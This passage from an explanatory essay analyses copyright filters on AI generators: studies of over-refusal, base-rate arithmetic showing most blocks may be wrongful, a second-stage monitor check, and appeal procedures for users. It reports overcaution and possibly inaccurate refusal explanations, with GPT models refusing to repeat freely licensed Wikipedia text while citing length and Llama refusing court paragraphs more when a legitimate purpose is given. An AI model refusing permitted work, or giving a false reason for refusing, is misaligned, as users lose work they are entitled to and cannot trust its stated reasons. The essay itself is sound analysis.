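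A more recent and narrower study, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), asked models to repeat passages from Wikipedia, which anyone may copy with credit. OpenAI's GPT models occasionally refused, citing the text's length and copyright. The researchers doubted the length explanation because the same models had complied with longer requests. A user therefore can't be sure that a refusal citing copyright came from a copyright check.

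As for missed copying, Xu and colleagues tested models that read images and found the lowest refusal rates for software documentation. The same model can be too strict about poems and too lax about manuals.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (October 2026) studied safety refusals, not copyright, but it bears on Halas's question about how to identify as the owner. It tested four small models on 1,652 paragraphs from judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, in three languages. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused at most 0.3 percent of the paragraphs. Llama 3.1 refused 19 percent, and 40 percent when a statement was added that placed the request at a supreme court. In English, that rate reached 69 percent. Explaining a legitimate reason may therefore make a refusal more likely, unless the developer can verify the reason.

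### A million outputs

Even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can block mostly lawful outputs, because few outputs copy anything. Suppose that a service produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are too similar to an earlier work. Its filter catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It blocks 900 outputs correctly and 49,950 wrongly, and misses 100 copies. If $s$ is the share of outputs that are too similar, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

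$$\frac{sr}{sr + (1-s)f}$$

| False-alarm rate | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 0.5% | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.05% | 900 | 500 | 64% |

Even the correct blocks could include some licensed pictures and parodies.

A developer could truthfully report that the first filter is right about 95 percent of the time, even though 98 percent of its blocks are mistakes. A filter that blocked nothing would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Catch rates like those on OpenAI's cards are therefore not very informative without a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary requests.

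A filter can still do more good than harm even if it wrongly blocks many outputs. Under the costs assumed earlier, $500 for each infringing output and 10 cents for each wrongful block, the 900 correct blocks save $450,000 and the 49,950 wrongful ones cost about $5,000. If each wrongful block costs $50 instead, they cost $2.5 million and the filter does much more harm than good. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, that cost would fall to about $250,000 and the filter would again do more good than harm.

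The rate of 1,000 copies per million outputs is also an assumption. If only ten outputs in a million were too similar, as in the earlier illustration, the better filter would wrongly block about 5,000 outputs to stop nine copies.

Running a second, more careful check on flagged outputs would reduce wrongful blocks at little cost. Suppose a matching program with a 5 percent false-alarm rate flags 50,850 outputs, and a monitor model then examines them. If the monitor confirms 95 percent of the real copies and clears 90 percent of the false alarms, the service blocks 855 copies and 4,995 lawful outputs, nearly matching a filter with a 0.5 percent false-alarm rate. At 0.7 cents per judgment, the second check costs about $360 per million outputs, compared with $7,000 if the monitor examined all of them. The monitor would have to be good at recognizing standard elements, because the matching program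 wrongly flags them.

Even low error rates produce many mistakes on the largest services. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. A copyright filter that wrongly blocked half a percent of them would block 20 million images a week by mistake. If one image in 1,000 were too similar to an earlier work and the filter missed a tenth of those, it would let through 400,000 a week.

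### Who bears each mistake

Wrongful blocks harm some users much more than others. A programmer who loses a Copilot suggestion has to write three lines of code. Daniel's users lose the summary of a contract they may be about to sign, and a filmmaker adapting Stoker's novel can't use the tool at all.

A missed copy harms the owner of the earlier work, and the overall catch rate doesn't show which owners a filter protects. In the example, the 900 blocked copies could all be of characters from big studios and the 100 missed ones could all be of characters like Odile, and the developer would still report a 90 percent catch rate. Under Sora's original rules, an owner had to know about the policy and request a block for each character, which is much easier for a studio than for an artist working alone.

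The courts that counted filters in developers' favor gave them little reason to reduce wrongful blocks. But users can switch to a competitor, which may be why OpenAI measured wrongful blocks for Sora.

Copyright owners also have better ways to object than users do. OpenAI accepted takedown requests from creators who thought a Sora video infringed their work. In its Sora 2 card, OpenAI promised to tell users about enforcement actions and let them respond, but this covered penalties and removed content. The card described no appeal for a user whose request for Dracula was blocked. Halas asked Google for an appeal process and learned that it had none.

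Under US law, when a website removes a user's upload after a copyright complaint, the user can send a counter-notice declaring that the removal was a mistake. To keep its legal protection, the site then generally has to restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. This procedure doesn't apply to pictures that a generator blocks before release, but a developer could adopt a similar one by releasing a blocked picture to a user who gives her name and states why the use is lawful, and keeping a record for the owner of the earlier work.

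Having people review appeals would be expensive. At the appeal rate and review time assumed earlier, a service with 20 million wrongful blocks a week would need about 4,200 full-time reviewers. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it would need about 42,000. A counter-notice avoids most of that work because the developer doesn't have to decide who is right. But a tote-bag seller could easily sign a false statement to get an infringing design unblocked.
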